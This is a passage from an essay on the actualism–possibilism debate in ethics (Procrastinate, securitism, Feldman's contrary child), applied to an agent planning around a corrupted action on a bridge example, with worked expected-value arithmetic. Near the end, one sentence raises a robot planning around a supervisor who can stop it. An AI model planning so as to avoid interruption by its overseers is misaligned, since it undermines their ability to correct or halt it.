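Moral philosophers consider a different kind of error, one that the agent is able to avoid. In an example that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986, someone asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Nobody could do it better, and he has enough time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, and the review would come very late or not at all, which is worse than if he had declined. Nair's *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism* quotes the passage, in which Jackson and Pargetter specify that neither incapacity nor outside interference would stop him from writing the review.

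Actualists judge an act by what would in fact happen if the agent did it, so they hold that Procrastinate ought to decline. Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts he can perform over his life, so they hold that Procrastinate ought to accept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains, the two sides can agree about everything he is able to do but disagree about which of those possibilities affect his obligations.

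The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having bad characters. According to actualism, Procrastinate has no duty to help, and the only reason is that he is disposed not to. In a more extreme case from the encyclopedia, a murderer could easily avoid killing anyone today or tomorrow. If he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow, but if he kills nobody today, he will choose to kill ten people tomorrow. Standard actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

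Possibilism has the opposite problem, since it can require an act that will foreseeably lead to the worst outcome. In Christopher Woodard's example, a nervous flyer would be best off buying a plane ticket and taking the flight, but she would not board the plane. Possibilism requires her to buy the ticket, even though she will waste her money. Possibilists reply that her unconditional obligation is to buy the ticket and board, but that, given that she won't board, she has a conditional obligation not to buy it.

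Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they agree that Procrastinate ought to accept and then write the review. They also hold that he ought to decline. The first judgment comes from comparing whole courses of action, and the second from comparing only what he might do now. He can meet all his obligations, because if he did accept and write, accepting would not lead to no review, and he would have had no duty to decline. The blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes their distinction between evaluating options and selecting which options to compare, and suggests that the dispute over selection is merely about words. That is plausible when someone is only assessing Procrastinate, but an agent that has to act needs to know which comparison to use.

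### What the agent can settle now

Under securitism, a middle position, the answer depends on what the agent's present intentions can bring about. Procrastinate ought to accept if firmly resolving today to write the review would lead him to write it, and to decline if he would put it off whatever he resolved. He should treat his later laziness as fixed only if no intention he can form now would overcome it.

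Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, assign values to the outcomes in a case of this kind. Alice is invited to her former partner's wedding. Going and staying sober is worth 20, declining and working on a paper is worth 15, and going and drinking is worth −20. In their version, she would drink at the wedding whatever she decided beforehand, so a securitist tells her to decline. If a decision now would keep her sober with probability p, the expected value of accepting would be 20p − 20(1 − p) = 40p − 20, which is more than 15 only if p is above 0.875.

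Critics object that securitism still excuses the worst dispositions, because a person with a more stubborn vice can settle less of what he will do in advance. Holly Smith, who published the first version of Procrastinate's case under the name Holly Goldman, proposed two levels of obligation. The agent's primary obligation is to follow the best plan he can secure now. His secondary obligation takes more of his actual character as given, and meeting only that one is better than meeting neither.

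### Two things to hold fixed on the bridge

On the bridge, the outside process may turn Forward into Jump, and the agent may intend Forward when Careful would be better. A planner at the start can take both possibilities as given, only the first, or neither.

| What the plan takes as given | Plan | Value it predicts | Value it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Short, then Forward | 9 | 3.6 |
| The corruption and the later intention to go Forward | Long | 6 | 6 |
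| The corruption only | Short, then Careful | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The second row gives the actualist's answer for an agent that will in fact intend Forward. An agent that maximises the empirical policy value is in this position. It predicts that it will choose badly on the bridge, just as Procrastinate might correctly predict that he would not write. Given that prediction, Long is the right choice.

The prediction is true only because of the agent's own rule for choosing actions, which a designer could change. The third row results from revising the later intention along with the present one, and it earns 0.3 more. On a securitist view, the choice between these two rows depends on whether the agent can now settle what it will intend on the bridge. If fixed software takes over there and always selects Forward, the agent should take Long. If a resolution to choose Careful would hold with probability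 p and the agent would otherwise intend Forward, Short is worth

0.9 × [7p + 4(1 − p)] = 3.6 + 2.7p

which exceeds 6 only if p is above 8/9. The required confidence is high because keeping the resolution gains 0.3 over Long and breaking it loses 2.4. Too little confidence also has a cost, as with the swimmer who stays ashore because she doubts that she would swim.

The first row may look like possibilism, since it imagines the best that could happen. But the definition in PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics*, an entry in an online index of philosophy, counts an act as something the agent could do only if an available schedule of intentions would bring it about. No schedule of intentions ensures that the environment executes Forward. The agent can only bring about a gamble between Forward and Jump, which is worth 4. If possibilists rank schedules of intentions by expected value,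 they choose Short, then Careful. (Michael Zimmerman, a leading possibilist, similarly defends a version based on the expected value of what an agent can intentionally do.)

### Errors that nobody can will away

Possibilists ignore Procrastinate's laziness because he can overcome it. They can insist that he accept because they can also insist that he write, and he is able to do both. An agent whose worn motor turns Forward into Jump cannot prevent the error by trying harder, so allowing for the fault does not excuse the agent from anything it could have done. Zimmerman holds that possibilism depends on what the agent can control, and the agent cannot control the corruption.

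Fred Feldman, another possibilist, describes a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. The child ought to turn right, and hundreds of lives depend on it, but nobody should tell him to turn right. His parents are in the position of an agent whose corruption rule swaps two actions. To get the best action, a right turn, they should tell him to turn left. Feldman argues that the best advice may be false, so even a possibilist, who judges the child by what he could do, will choose the instruction based on how he would respond to it.

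A player's own trembles are harder to classify, because van Damme's concept separates a player's own errors from those of others, whereas ethical views based on control separate errors the agent can prevent from those she can't. A clumsy slip is the player's own error, but she can't prevent it once she has done her best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a lack of dexterity or ignorance can also make it true that someone would act badly later. If such slips really happen, a player has the same reason to allow for her own as for anyone else's.

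The planner may still have reasons to disregard an outside corruption. A designer may not want a robot to plan around a supervisor who can stop it, but that reason concerns who should control the robot. The corruption may also end before it matters. If q is the probability that it has stopped by the time the agent reaches the bridge, intending Forward there is worth 10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q, which is more than the 7 for Careful when q is above one half. The agent should then plan as if there were no corruption, but only because it has accounted for the chance that the corruption will persist.
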